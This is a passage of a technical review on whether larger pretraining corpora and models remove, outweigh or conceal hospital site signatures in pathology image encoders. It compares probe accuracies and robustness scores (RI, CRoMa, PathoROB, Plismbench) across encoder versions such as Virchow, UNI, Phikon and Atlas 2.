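# Whether larger pretraining corpora and models remove or conceal site signatures in medical image encoders

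## What site signatures are and how they are measured in an encoder

A medical image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, which smaller models then use to find tumours, grade them or predict how a patient will fare. Encoders for digitised tissue slides have grown quickly. A well-known one from 2023 was trained on about 6,000 slides, while the largest in 2026 was trained on 5.5 million and has two billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Part of the reason for this growth is that larger collections can be more varied. Alber, Milbich and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas 2*, link the promise of such encoders to the range of diseases, stains and scanners in a very large training collection, which should make the output reliable across hospitals.

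Each hospital, laboratory or biobank that prepares and scans slides (a "site") leaves recognisable technical traces on them, called its site signature. These signatures do no harm unless they correlate with the diagnosis. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant cases to a training set and another mostly benign ones, a diagnostic model can score well by recognising the hospital, but it will then misjudge a malignant slide from the "benign" hospital. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. They disagree about whether larger pretraining corpora and models remove site signatures from the encoder's output, leave them unchanged, or make them harder to notice. Much of the disagreement depends on how the signatures are measured.

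### How a slide picks up a signature

A slide begins as a piece of tissue from an operation or a biopsy. The laboratory preserves the tissue by freezing it or by soaking it in formalin and embedding it in paraffin wax. A technician cuts a section a few thousandths of a millimetre thick, lays it on glass and stains it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then photographs the slide at high magnification.

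The resulting image is far too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into tiles. In *Pathology foundation models for training-free case retrieval in salivary gland tumors* (2026), for example, the scanner recorded one pixel for every 0.25 micrometres of tissue. At that resolution, a section 15 millimetres square fills an image 60,000 pixels on a side. Each tile covered a square 256 micrometres wide, so the same section would yield about 3,400 tiles.

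Sites differ at every one of these steps. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) lists the differences. Freezing and formalin produce different artefacts. The colour and strength of the stain depend on its formulation and on how long the slide sits in it. Scanners vary in calibration, resolution and magnification, and file compression adds further artefacts. Some of these differences are visible to the naked eye. In one public collection of lymph-node slides, the tiles from Utrecht are much more purple than those from Nijmegen.

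Howard and colleagues also list a nontechnical cause, which is that hospitals treat different patients. A site label combines all these causes, so researchers have to vary one deliberately to separate its effect. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* did this with stains and scanners on soft-tissue tumours, and Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, simulate stain differences of a known size. Most work on encoders relies on the site label alone.

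### Site recognition in The Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 tumour types, to which hundreds of sites contributed tissue. Many pathology models were trained on it, and many of those were also tested on it. Howard and colleagues used TCGA data from over 3,000 patients with six kinds of cancer to test how far a network could exploit site signatures.

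A convolutional network, an image classifier of the generation before today's encoders, was trained to recognise which site had submitted a slide. Its performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Averaged over sites, the AUROC ranged from 0.964 for squamous-cell lung cancer to 0.998 for clear-cell kidney cancer. A second network, given only clinical facts about the patients and no images, averaged 0.623. So most of the information that identified the site was in the images and could not have come only from the patient characteristics that hospitals record.

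The standard remedy at the time was stain normalisation, software that shifts the colours of every slide towards a common reference. It helped a little, but the average AUROC for predicting site stayed above 0.850 in all six cancers with each normalisation method the team tried, even when they reduced the images to greyscale. Their pixel statistics suggest this was because normalisation had little effect on texture, meaning how the brightness of one pixel relates to that of its neighbours. Texture differed between sites more than colour did, and normalisation mainly evened out some simple colour measures, such as the average red value.

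A small simulation supports the same reading. The team had a network pick out 23 target slides from 69 breast cancer slides, all contributed by the University of Pittsburgh. The targets could differ from the other slides biologically, through a higher share of oestrogen-receptor-negative tumours, or technically, through an artificial staining fault. When many targets had the fault, the biological difference hardly affected accuracy. When all 23 had it, the AUROC reached 1.00, and the most effective normalisation lowered it only to 0.934.

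None of this proves that diagnostic models use the site. Howard and colleagues tested that by changing how the models were validated. Ordinary three-fold cross-validation splits the slides into three parts, trains on two and tests on the third, in rotation. Slides from the same hospital then appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can score better by learning that a hospital's patients mostly progress. Their alternative, preserved-site cross-validation, keeps all of a site's slides in one part. An optimisation routine chooses which sites to group together so that each part has a similar share of patients with the feature being predicted.

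Across 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, the AUROC fell by 0.069 on average when training and validation data came from different sites. Of the 56 features that were predictable under ordinary validation, 51 lost accuracy and 20 were no longer detectable. The losses varied widely. The AUROC for genomic ancestry in breast cancer fell from 0.798 to 0.507, about chance level, and for PIK3R1 mutation in squamous-cell lung cancer it fell from 0.614 to 0.386. Features that a pathologist can see, such as tumour grade, held up well, as did some molecular features with a known effect on tissue, such as BRAF mutation in colorectal cancer. Normalising the stains first did not prevent these losses, and even with greyscale images about 85% of the predictable features still declined.

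The ancestry result shows the mechanism most directly. Of the sites that contributed breast slides, only the University of Chicago had mostly patients of African ancestry. Models trained the ordinary way wrongly assigned African ancestry to Chicago patients of European ancestry significantly more often than models that had never trained on Chicago slides.

Part of these drops could be due to chance, because several of the mutations were rare. Keeping sites apart can also erase a true link between tissue and outcome if that link exists at only one site. But the main finding, that a network can identify the site from the slide after colour correction, does not depend on the drops.

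### Encoders, pretraining and embeddings

Howard and colleagues trained supervised networks on labelled slides, with a separate network for each question. In current practice, developers first train one large general-purpose encoder, commonly called a foundation model, on unlabelled slides. This phase is called pretraining. Others then freeze the encoder, run their own tiles through it, and train a small model on the output for their task. The output for one tile is a list of numbers called its embedding. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) compared 20 encoders, whose embeddings ranged from 384 to 4,608 numbers. Embeddings can be thought of as points in a space, where tiles that the encoder treats as similar lie close together.

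Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels and derives its training targets from the images themselves. In the DINO family of methods, which most pathology encoders use, training takes several different crops of the same tile and passes them through two copies of the network. It then adjusts one copy so that its output for one crop matches the other copy's output for another. Over a billion or so repetitions, the output comes to emphasize features that the crops share.

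Crops of one tile share their stain and scanner as well as their tissue, so an output that responds to a purple cast helps match them, much as one that responds to the shape of a gland does. Training programs usually alter the colours of the crops at random to weaken this effect. Grisi and colleagues point out that self-supervised training rewards any structure that recurs in the data, including technical artefacts. So training without site labels is no reason to expect site signatures to vanish from embeddings.

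Pathology encoders have grown steeply in both training data and network size. *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) lists 6,093 training slides for Phikon, 171,189 for Prov-GigaPath, 1.5 million for Virchow and 3.1 million for its successor, Virchow2. Phikon's slides, all from TCGA, gave about 43 million tiles according to the survey *A new era in computational pathology*; Prov-GigaPath's gave 1.3 billion. Phikon has 86 million parameters, compared with 632 million in Virchow2 and 1.85 billion in the larger version that the *Virchow2* paper also introduced. Atlas 2, which Alber and colleagues released in January 2026, has two billion parameters and trained on 5.5 million slides, about 900 times as many as Phikon, from the Charité in Berlin, LMU Munich and the Mayo Clinic.

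### Probes

Researchers measure site signatures by freezing the encoder and training a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the site of each tile from its embedding alone. The probe's accuracy on tiles it has not seen is the encoder's site predictability. Training the same kind of probe to predict tissue class, such as tumour or normal, gives a figure for comparison. Papers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, so that a large site cannot dominate the result. Chance accuracy is then one divided by the number of sites.

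A linear probe multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight for each site, adds up the results and picks the site with the highest total. It learns the weights from examples. *Open-source framework for detecting bias and overfitting for large pathology images* (2025) trained a linear probe for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) on frozen Phikon-v2 embeddings of lung cancer tiles from TCGA, then averaged the accuracy over three splits of the data.

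A k-NN probe involves no training and predicts an embedding's label by taking the majority label among the k closest embeddings. The distance used is normally cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

The two probes can disagree, because distance depends on all the numbers in an embedding together, while a linear probe can concentrate on a few. If one number out of a thousand encoded the site and the other 999 described tissue, a linear probe would predict the site from that number, but the number would barely affect the distances used by k-NN. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) found a milder version of this in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 TCGA tiles from five sites. With k-NN (k = 3), Virchow2 was the only encoder whose embeddings revealed cancer type more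 readily than site. Yet logistic regression, a linear probe, on Virchow2's 1,280-number embeddings identified the correct site for 95.7% of tiles and the correct cancer type for 78.6%.

### Scores for which signal dominates

A probe shows whether the embeddings contain information about the site, but it does not directly measure whether the encoder places a tile nearer to tiles of the same disease or to tiles from the same hospital. Three scores are meant to measure this. Two of them have the same name, so applying all three to one example will help tell them apart.

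Suppose the ten nearest neighbours of a tumour tile from hospital A are five tumour tiles from the same hospital, two tumour tiles from other hospitals, and three normal tiles from hospital A. A k-NN probe would get both labels right, with seven of the ten votes for the correct class and eight for the correct site.

De Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index (RI) in 2025 as a plain ratio:

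RI (2025) = neighbours of the same class ÷ neighbours from the same site

In the example this is 7/8, or 0.875. The actual score uses the 50 nearest neighbours of each tile and sums both counts over all tiles in the dataset before dividing. A value of 1 means that class and site influence which tiles are neighbours equally, and the index has no upper limit.

The five neighbours that share both class and site sit on both sides of that division. They carry no information about which signal brought them close, yet they drag the ratio towards 1. With 45 of them instead of five, the result would be 47/48, which looks almost perfectly balanced although site still beats class three to two among the neighbours that can tell the signals apart. The 2026 version keeps only those:

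RI (2026) = same class, other site ÷ (same class, other site + other class, same site)

The example now gives 2/5, or 0.40, however many neighbours share both tissue class and site. This version runs from 0 to 1 with a neutral point of 0.5, so the example leans towards site. It also changes how k is chosen, finding the k that best predicts tissue class for each encoder and then using the median of those values for all encoders. It skips neighbours from the same slide as the tile, since two tiles from one slide resemble each other for trivial reasons. A tile with neither informative kind of neighbour among its k nearest drops out of the sum. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so an encoder's "RI" is hard to interpret without the year of the version used.

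Grisi and colleagues proposed the Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) in July 2026. A confounder is a variable that muddles a comparison, here the site. CRoMa replaces counts by distances. For each tile one searches outward, as far as necessary, for the five nearest tiles of the same class from other sites, and takes their mean distance, d_SO (S for same class, O for other site). One does likewise for the five nearest tiles of another class from the same site, which gives d_OS. Then:

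CRoMa = (d_OS − d_SO) ÷ (d_OS + d_SO)

CRoMa lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when tissue of the same class from other sites is closer than different tissue from the same site. If the mean distances in the example are 0.20 and 0.30, respectively, CRoMa is (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.20, and the different tissue is 1.5 times as far away.

| Score | Calculation in the example | Value | Neutral value | Which signal leads |
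|---|---|---|---|---|
| RI, 2025 version | 7 ÷ 8 | 0.875 | 1 | site, slightly |
| RI, 2026 version | 2 ÷ (2 + 3) | 0.40 | 0.5 | site |
| CRoMa | (0.30 − 0.20) ÷ (0.30 + 0.20) | 0.20 | 0 | class |

One tile can have an RI that favours the site and a CRoMa that favours biology, because RI counts neighbours and CRoMa compares mean distances. Suppose the five nearest same-class tiles from other sites lie at distances 0.05, 0.06, 0.29, 0.30 and 0.30, and the five nearest other-class tiles from the same site at 0.27, 0.27, 0.28, 0.34 and 0.34. The means are 0.20 and 0.30, as before, so CRoMa favours biology. If the tenth neighbour lies at 0.28, the window of ten contains two of the first group and three of the second, so RI favours the site. The closeness of the first two matches doesn't affect the count, but it lowers their group's mean distance a good deal.

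CRoMa gives every tile its own score. Grisi and colleagues summarise an encoder's scores by the median, the share of tiles at or below zero, and the mean of the worst tenth. The guide to their software package, *croma*, recommends reading that last figure alongside the average, since a good average can conceal a group of tiles on which the site has the stronger influence.

### The PathoROB benchmark

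All these scores need tiles of known class and site, with the classes suitably balanced across sites. If every tumour tile came from one hospital and every normal tile from another, no score could separate the effect of class from that of site. PathoROB provides a balanced set of tiles, and its central score is the 2026 version of the RI. Researchers at the Berlin institute BIFOLD, the company Aignostics, LMU Munich and the Netherlands Cancer Institute published the benchmark in June 2026. Aignostics also develops Atlas 2, one of the competing encoders.

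The benchmark has four datasets with about 100,000 tiles, 28 biological classes and 34 sites in all. They come from three public sources, which *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) lists as CAMELYON, TCGA and a set of oesophageal cancer slides known as Tolkach ESCA. Three of the four are complete grids:

- Camelyon has lymph-node tissue from breast cancer patients, tumour or normal, from two Dutch hospitals, with 5,100 tiles for each combination of class and site.
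- TCGA 4×4 has four cancer types from four sites, with 360 tiles per combination.
- Tolkach ESCA has six kinds of oesophageal tissue from three sites, with 500 tiles per combination.

The fourth, TCGA 2×2, consists of 94 small comparisons, each with two classes and two sites. It provides most of the benchmark's variety of classes and sites.

PathoROB also tests how site signatures affect downstream predictions. It trains linear probes to predict tissue class on a series of training sets in which class and site are increasingly associated. Cramér's V measures this association, from 0, where site provides no information about class, to 1, where site fully determines class. The size of the training set and the totals for each class and site stay the same throughout. PathoROB then tests every probe on balanced tiles, some from the training sites and some from unseen sites. If an encoder's embeddings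 lead the probe to use site as a shortcut for predicting class, accuracy falls as V rises.

PathoROB reports this as the average performance drop, the mean percentage loss relative to accuracy at V = 0. Grisi and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't account for chance accuracy. In a two-class task, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 and a fall from 0.95 to 0.79 are both drops of about 17%, but the first removes all of the accuracy above chance and the second removes about a third of it. Their replacement, the normalised integrated performance degradation (nIPD), divides the change in accuracy by the accuracy above chance at V = 0 and takes the area under the curve from V = 0 to V = 1. An nIPD of zero means no loss, and more negative values mean a larger loss.

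Plismbench, a separate benchmark that Alber and colleagues also ran, compares embeddings across scanners and stains without using disease classes. Its headline figure is the mean of four numbers: the average cosine similarity over all pairs, and three rates at which matching tiles appear among the ten nearest neighbours when the scanner, the stain or both have changed. It therefore tests sensitivity to scanner and stain, but not to anything else that distinguishes one hospital from another.

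### Removed, outweighed or hidden

An encoder can improve on one of these measures and not change on another, because people describe three different outcomes as "robust".

Site information is removed when no classifier can recover the site from the embedding better than by guessing. If a linear probe beats chance, site information remains. Chance performance by a linear probe is good evidence of removal but not proof, because a more flexible classifier might still recover the site. The RI and CRoMa provide no evidence about removal.

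Site information is outweighed when it remains in the embedding but biology has more influence than site on which tiles lie close together. An RI (2026 version) above 0.5 or a positive median CRoMa shows this. Either result is compatible with a linear probe identifying nearly every site.

Site information is hidden when the usual measurement detects little of it but a diagnostic model can still exploit it. One form would appear as a k-NN probe that predicts site at near chance while a linear probe does far better. Another appears as a favourable median CRoMa with a strongly negative worst tenth. These checks require recorded site labels. If a scanner change or a new batch of stain went unrecorded, only a test on slides from unseen sites has a chance of exposing the shortcut.

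## The case that larger and newer encoders carry weaker site signatures

The case for scale starts with the variety of the pretraining data. If every slide comes from one laboratory, every gland has that laboratory's shade of pink, and a detector that responds only to glands of that shade works on the whole corpus. If the corpus also includes slides from laboratories that stain darker, cut thicker or scan more sharply, that detector misses most glands, so training should favour one that responds to shape. An encoder trained on thousands of combinations of stain and scanner should also work on slides from a new hospital, because something in the corpus probably looked similar.

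*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* says, roughly, that encoders pretrained on multi-centre corpora should resist stain and scanner variation better than a convolutional network trained on everyday photographs. In *HERO*, a report on an encoder from Caris Life Sciences, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that the mix of scanners, stains and hospitals in an archive determines what the encoder treats as normal. On that account, an unusual stain stands out only if the archive held few slides like it.

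Random recolouring of the training crops already supplies some artificial variety. HERO's training, for example, splits each crop into a haematoxylin part, an eosin part and a remainder, and alters each one separately. But Howard and colleagues found that sites differed more in texture than in colour, and a recoloured tile keeps most of its texture. Slides from many laboratories are the obvious source of the variety that recolouring misses.

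Network size is a separate factor, because a bigger network can represent more tissue features. If its embedding separates tumour from normal tissue more sharply while the site's contribution stays the same, the site has less influence on which tiles lie close together.

The argument is incomplete because the crops that DINO-style training matches still share a stain and a scanner. A varied corpus discourages an encoder from detecting glands in only one shade, but it does not penalise the encoder for also recording the shade. Random recolouring does penalise this, but only for the kinds of change it simulates. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that the tissue signal will come to outweigh the site signal, but much less reason to expect that the site will become undetectable.

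### PathoROB's results on twenty encoders

The PathoROB study scored 20 encoders for robustness, and BIFOLD reports that all of them fell short. Larger models with more varied training data did best, along with vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a prostate cancer benchmark, reports that scores in an earlier version of the study ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and that robustness correlated with training data size at 0.692.

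The correlation is fairly strong. Its square is 0.48, so the size of the training data is associated with about half of the variation between encoders. It is hard to say how much of that is due to size itself, since encoders trained on more slides also tend to have data from more hospitals, bigger networks and later training recipes. Even at the highest RI, 0.877, about one in eight of the informative neighbours shares the tile's hospital but not its tissue.

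Li and colleagues plotted the RI of six public encoders, averaged over Camelyon, TCGA 2×2 and Tolkach ESCA, against the number of pretraining slides. The RI rises with each increase in slide count, from 0.469 for Phikon-v2 (60,000 slides) to 0.598 for UNI (100,000), 0.630 for Prov-GigaPath (171,000), 0.757 for UNI2-h (350,000), 0.814 for H-optimus-1 (1 million) and 0.861 for Virchow2 (3.1 million). A straight line through these points, with slides on a logarithmic scale, rises by about 0.22 for every tenfold increase in slides.

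This is probably the most favourable picture of scale so far, and it depends on the choice of encoders. In tests by Grisi and colleagues, Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, has a Camelyon RI of 0.013, while H-optimus-1, trained on a corpus of similar size, has an RI of 0.664. HERO itself, trained on 575,000 slides from a single laboratory, lies about 0.15 above the line.

Slide count alone does not explain the vision-language result either. CONCH, a vision-language encoder with 86 million parameters, was trained on about 21,000 slides, yet its median CRoMa on Camelyon (0.20) equals that of Virchow2, which was trained on about 145 times as many slides. A plausible reason is that captions mostly describe tissue. If training pulls an image towards its caption, two tumours with the same description end up close together even when their stains differ.

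Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, found a similar ordering for whole slides. They averaged the tile embeddings of each slide and tested six encoders on four datasets, each with slides from two hospitals. The hospital had the least effect on embeddings from CONCH and KEEP, the two vision-language models. The effect was largest for KAIKO, followed by H-optimus-1, which was trained on more than a million slides.

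### Successive versions of the same encoder

Comparisons between unrelated encoders mix together all the differences in how they were developed. A new version of an encoder at least has the same developer as the old one, and often shares some data and code. Grisi and colleagues scored the old and new encoders in five vision-only pairs with the 2026 RI on three PathoROB datasets. de Jong and colleagues had earlier scored three of the same pairs on TCGA tiles with the 2025 RI. The 2025 RI is neutral at 1, and the 2026 RI is neutral at 0.5.

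| Pair | Pretraining slides | Parameters | RI (2025), TCGA | RI (2026), Camelyon | RI (2026), TCGA 4×4 | RI (2026), Tolkach ESCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 1.5M → 3.1M | 632M → 632M | 0.93 → 1.2 | 0.751 → 0.806 | 0.697 → 0.771 | 0.935 → 0.954 |
| UNI → UNI2-h | 100k → over 350k | 307M → 681M | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.108 → 0.515 | 0.673 → 0.711 | 0.880 → 0.916 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 500k → over 1M | 1.1B → 1.1B | no score | 0.659 → 0.664 | 0.707 → 0.775 | 0.911 → 0.940 |
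| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 6k → 58k | 86M → 307M | 0.84 → 0.74 | 0.009 → 0.019 | 0.577 → 0.550 | 0.772 → 0.741 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | over 1M for both | 86M → 307M | no score | 0.057 → 0.013 | 0.600 → 0.577 | 0.774 → 0.624 |

For Virchow, UNI and H-optimus, the newer version has the higher RI in every comparison, which supports the view that larger and newer encoders carry weaker site signatures. The gains appear in tissue from lymph nodes, oesophagus and several cancers, and both versions of the index agree for two of the three families.

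The Virchow pair is the most interesting of these because the network did not grow. Virchow2 trained on twice as many slides but slightly fewer tiles, 1.9 billion instead of 2 billion, which fits a claim about variety better than one about volume. Sources differ on where the extra slides came from. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* lists Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York for Virchow, and the same hospital plus "diverse global institutions" for Virchow2. Grisi and colleagues list only the New York hospital for both. If the review is right, the pair comes close to testing the effect of adding hospitals while keeping network size the same. But Virchow2 also trained on mixed magnifications and used a new term in its training objective to spread the embeddings apart, and either change could also explain a difference between the two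 models.

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* compared encoders on biomarkers, tissue properties and patient outcomes. Its findings suggest that the diversity of the training data matters more for accuracy than its volume. This is only indirect evidence about site signatures.

Phikon and Hibou show the opposite trend. Phikon-v2 was trained on almost ten times as many slides as Phikon and has more than three times the parameters, but its RI is lower on three of the four tests. On the fourth, Camelyon, both versions are too close to zero for the difference to be meaningful. De Jong and colleagues examined TCGA tiles that a k-NN classifier assigned to the wrong cancer type and checked which hospital the misleading neighbours came from. For Phikon-v2, the closest of these neighbours came from the tile's own hospital in more than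 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

The two Hibou models come closest to a test of network size alone because both drew on the same archive, although the larger one, Hibou-L, also trained on more tiles (1.2 billion against 512 million for Hibou-B). Hibou-L has the lower RI on all three datasets, and the change is especially large on Camelyon. When the other Camelyon tiles are ranked from nearest to farthest from a given tile, the first one that shows the same tissue but comes from the other hospital is typically at rank 1,211 for Hibou-B and rank 9,089 for Hibou-L. Each hospital contributed only 10,200 tiles, so Hibou-L comes close to separating the dataset by hospital.

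Another caution about the Camelyon column is that the 2026 RI excludes most of the tiles because they have no informative neighbour. UNI's 0.108 is based on 9.6% of the tiles and UNI2-h's 0.515 on 13.0%. CRoMa, which scores every tile, shows a change in the same direction, but it looks smaller. From UNI to UNI2-h, the median CRoMa rises from −0.03 to 0.04, and the share of tiles at or below zero falls from 65% to 37%. That share also falls from 22% to 13% for Virchow and from 32% to 22% for H-optimus.

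An RI can rise because the tissue signal is stronger or because the site signal is weaker, and the index does not distinguish the two. Plismbench helps separate them because it leaves out disease classes. If UNI2-h were much less sensitive to stain and scanner, its Plismbench score should be well above UNI's. Alber and colleagues measured 36.0 for UNI2-h and 38.5 for UNI on a scale of 100. Li and colleagues, using a different set of published results, list 0.332 and 0.325 on a scale of 1. In both comparisons, more than tripling the number of slides and doubling the size of the network did almost nothing for consistency across scanners and stains. The large gain on Camelyon therefore probably came from a stronger tissue signal.

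### Atlas and Atlas 2

Atlas 2 is the best evidence that a site signature can itself weaken. Alber and colleagues compared it with its predecessor, Atlas, and with Virchow2, the strongest competitor in their robustness tests. They report all scores multiplied by 100.

| Test | Atlas | Virchow2 | Atlas 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RI (2026), Camelyon | 78.5 | 79.9 | 94.0 |
| RI (2026), TCGA 2×2 | 82.6 | 82.2 | 87.9 |
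| RI (2026), Tolkach ESCA | 93.8 | 95.4 | 96.4 |
| Plismbench | 41.1 | 46.4 | 64.5 |
| Average | 74.0 | 76.0 | 85.7 |

On Camelyon, the share of informative neighbours that match the hospital and not the tissue falls from 21.5% for Atlas to 6.0% for Atlas 2. The Plismbench result matters more here, because a jump from 41.1 to 64.5 means that the embedding of a piece of tissue changes much less when someone rescans or restains it, and a stronger tissue signal alone would not easily produce that. The RI results are also close to the trend of Li and colleagues. The line through the six public encoders reaches about 0.96 when extended to 5.5 million slides, and the three RI scores of Atlas 2 average 0.93.

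Between Atlas and Atlas 2, the developers expanded the corpus, enlarged the network to two billion parameters and improved the training recipe, so the gain could have come from any of these changes. They describe the new recipe as an adaptation of their earlier methods with selected parts of DINOv3 and "novel developments", which they do not specify. They do not report a version with the old recipe and the new corpus, or the reverse, so the gain cannot be divided among the three changes. A 22-million-parameter model that they trained to copy Atlas 2 scores 67.7 on Plismbench, higher than Atlas 2 itself, which suggests that the finished encoder does not need to be large to score well.

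The Atlas 2 report also involves a conflict of interest, because it shares five authors with the PathoROB study: Maximilian Alber, Jonas Dippel, Lukas Ruff, Klaus-Robert Müller and Frederick Klauschen. BIFOLD says that Aignostics "explicitly positioned" Atlas 2 to address the trade-offs that PathoROB had exposed. A team that knows a benchmark well can choose among candidate models by their scores on it, even if it trains on none of the benchmark's tiles. The improvement on that benchmark would then be real but would carry over less fully to other hospitals. Plismbench partly addresses this concern, because a different group built it.

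Other groups get similar scores when they repeat the calculation. Grisi and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center recomputed the 2026 RI with their own software. On Camelyon, their values for the six encoders in Li and colleagues' trend are within 0.04 of those on the public leaderboard Li and colleagues used, and the encoders rank in the same order. Alber and colleagues get 79.9 for Virchow2 where the others get 80.6, and attribute such differences to a different method of resizing images.

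Results from other kinds of tests are more mixed for newer encoders. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports encouraging robustness for UNI2, Virchow and a slide-level model called TITAN on soft-tissue tumours, particularly when the diagnostic model's training data included a few slides with varied stains. But Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, found that robustness to simulated image changes levelled off beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters, and *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) finds that encoders with larger training sets were no better at recognising similar tissue across domains.

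### Site accuracy does not follow the index

If scale weakened site signatures in the full sense, a probe should identify the site less accurately with each new encoder version. The k-NN probes of Grisi and colleagues and the linear probes of de Jong and colleagues allow this comparison. De Jong and colleagues used the 1,280-dimensional embeddings for the two Virchow models.

| Pair | k-NN, Camelyon (2 sites) | k-NN, TCGA 4×4 (4 sites) | k-NN, Tolkach ESCA (3 sites) | Linear probe, TCGA (5 sites) |
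|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow → Virchow2 | 0.944 → 0.957 | 0.653 → 0.589 | 0.654 → 0.538 | 0.932 → 0.957 |
| UNI → UNI2-h | 0.999 → 0.986 | 0.707 → 0.734 | 0.817 → 0.729 | 0.956 → 0.960 |
| H-optimus-0 → H-optimus-1 | 0.965 → 0.978 | 0.691 → 0.672 | 0.689 → 0.631 | no score |
| Phikon → Phikon-v2 | 1.000 → 0.999 | 0.786 → 0.779 | 0.877 → 0.870 | 0.987 → 0.993 |
| Hibou-B → Hibou-L | 0.999 → 1.000 | 0.719 → 0.737 | 0.901 → 0.941 | no score |
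| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Virchow's results on Camelyon complicate this argument. Its RI rose from 0.751 to 0.806 and its median CRoMa from 0.16 to 0.20, but over the same step the probe's score for identifying the hospital also rose, from 0.944 to 0.957. Tissue had more influence on the embeddings, yet the site became slightly easier to identify. H-optimus shows the same pattern on Camelyon.

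These results seem to disagree because the measures use different neighbours. For a typical tile, the nearest tile with the same tissue from the other hospital is at rank 194 in Virchow and rank 111 in Virchow2. The nearest tile with different tissue from the same hospital moved slightly farther away, from rank 450 to 476. Both changes favour tissue, and the RI and CRoMa rose with them. But the probe predicts the hospital by a vote among only the 11 closest tiles, so changes around rank 111 don't affect it. Across the 20 encoders, 86% to 93% of the neighbours in the chosen window share both the tissue and the hospital, so the vote is almost always correct.

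From the other two datasets alone, one could reasonably conclude that newer encoders hold less information about the hospital. From Virchow to Virchow2, site accuracy fell from 0.654 to 0.538 on Tolkach ESCA, which removes over a third of the margin above guessing, and from 0.653 to 0.589 on TCGA 4×4. For the three families whose RI rose, site accuracy fell in six of nine comparisons.

Grisi and colleagues' k-NN probe used the 71 closest tiles on TCGA 4×4 and the 61 closest on Tolkach ESCA. With that many neighbors, the vote includes tiles of the same tissue from other hospitals, so an encoder that groups tissue better will lower the probe's site accuracy. k-NN accuracy can therefore fall because tissue outweighs site more strongly, even if the embeddings have lost no site information.

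Low site accuracy also doesn't by itself show that an encoder is good. Grisi and colleagues included DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs and not specifically on pathology slides. The probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital from its embeddings is 0.912 on Camelyon and 0.492 on Tolkach ESCA, lower on each dataset than for any of the 20 pathology encoders. Its Camelyon RI of 0.561 is higher than that of UNI2-h. But it is worse at recognising tissue than every pathology encoder on all three datasets. Part of what pathology pretraining adds is sensitivity to slide detail in general, including the marks left by the laboratory.

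With the linear probe, which does not depend on a window, site accuracy rose in all three pairs, but by no more than about the spread between test folds (0.022 and 0.016 for the two Virchow models). This looks more like no change than a worsening. Accuracy in predicting cancer type rose more in two of the pairs, from 0.727 to 0.786 for Virchow and from 0.713 to 0.754 for UNI.

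## The case that scaling raises accuracy and leaves site information in place

A new encoder version usually recognises cancer types better than the one it replaces, but de Jong and colleagues found that linear probes identify the site just as accurately from the new embeddings as from the old. People who think scaling raises accuracy and leaves site information in place would expect this, because most encoders are trained in a way that rewards encoding the site.

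### What two crops of a tile have in common

UNI, Prov-GigaPath and Virchow all learned with the method that *DINOv2* (2023) describes. The method belongs to the DINO family, so two copies of the network, here called the student and the teacher, process differently recoloured crops of each tile in a batch. Each copy ends in a long list of scores, one for each "prototype", a reference point that the network learns along the way. A standard function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With p_s for the student's probabilities and p_t for the teacher's, the training program tries to make this quantity small:

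L = −Σ p_t log p_s

The sum runs over all prototypes. L is small when the student and teacher, given different crops of the same tile, assign them to the same prototypes. Training adjusts the student to lower L, and the teacher is a running average of the student's past versions.

A network could meet this requirement by giving every tile the same output, so DINOv2 also pushes the outputs of different tiles apart. The Sinkhorn-Knopp procedure adjusts the teacher's probabilities until the tiles in a batch spread evenly over the prototypes. Another term in the objective, KoLeo, penalises embeddings that lie close to their nearest neighbour in the batch. Older methods, known as contrastive, separate outputs more directly by treating the other images in the batch as "negatives" and pushing each output away from theirs.

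Suppose half of a batch comes from Utrecht, where the tiles are more purple, and half from Nijmegen. A network can partly meet both requirements by sending purple tiles to one half of the prototypes and the rest to the other half, because two crops of a Utrecht tile then land in the same half and the batch spreads across the prototypes.

Random recolouring can make hue useless for matching crops, but it leaves sharpness, grain and compression traces mostly unchanged. DINOv2 also trains the student to process a crop with some patches masked and match the teacher's output for those patches. The stain and sharpness of the visible patches are good predictors of the stain and sharpness of the masked ones.

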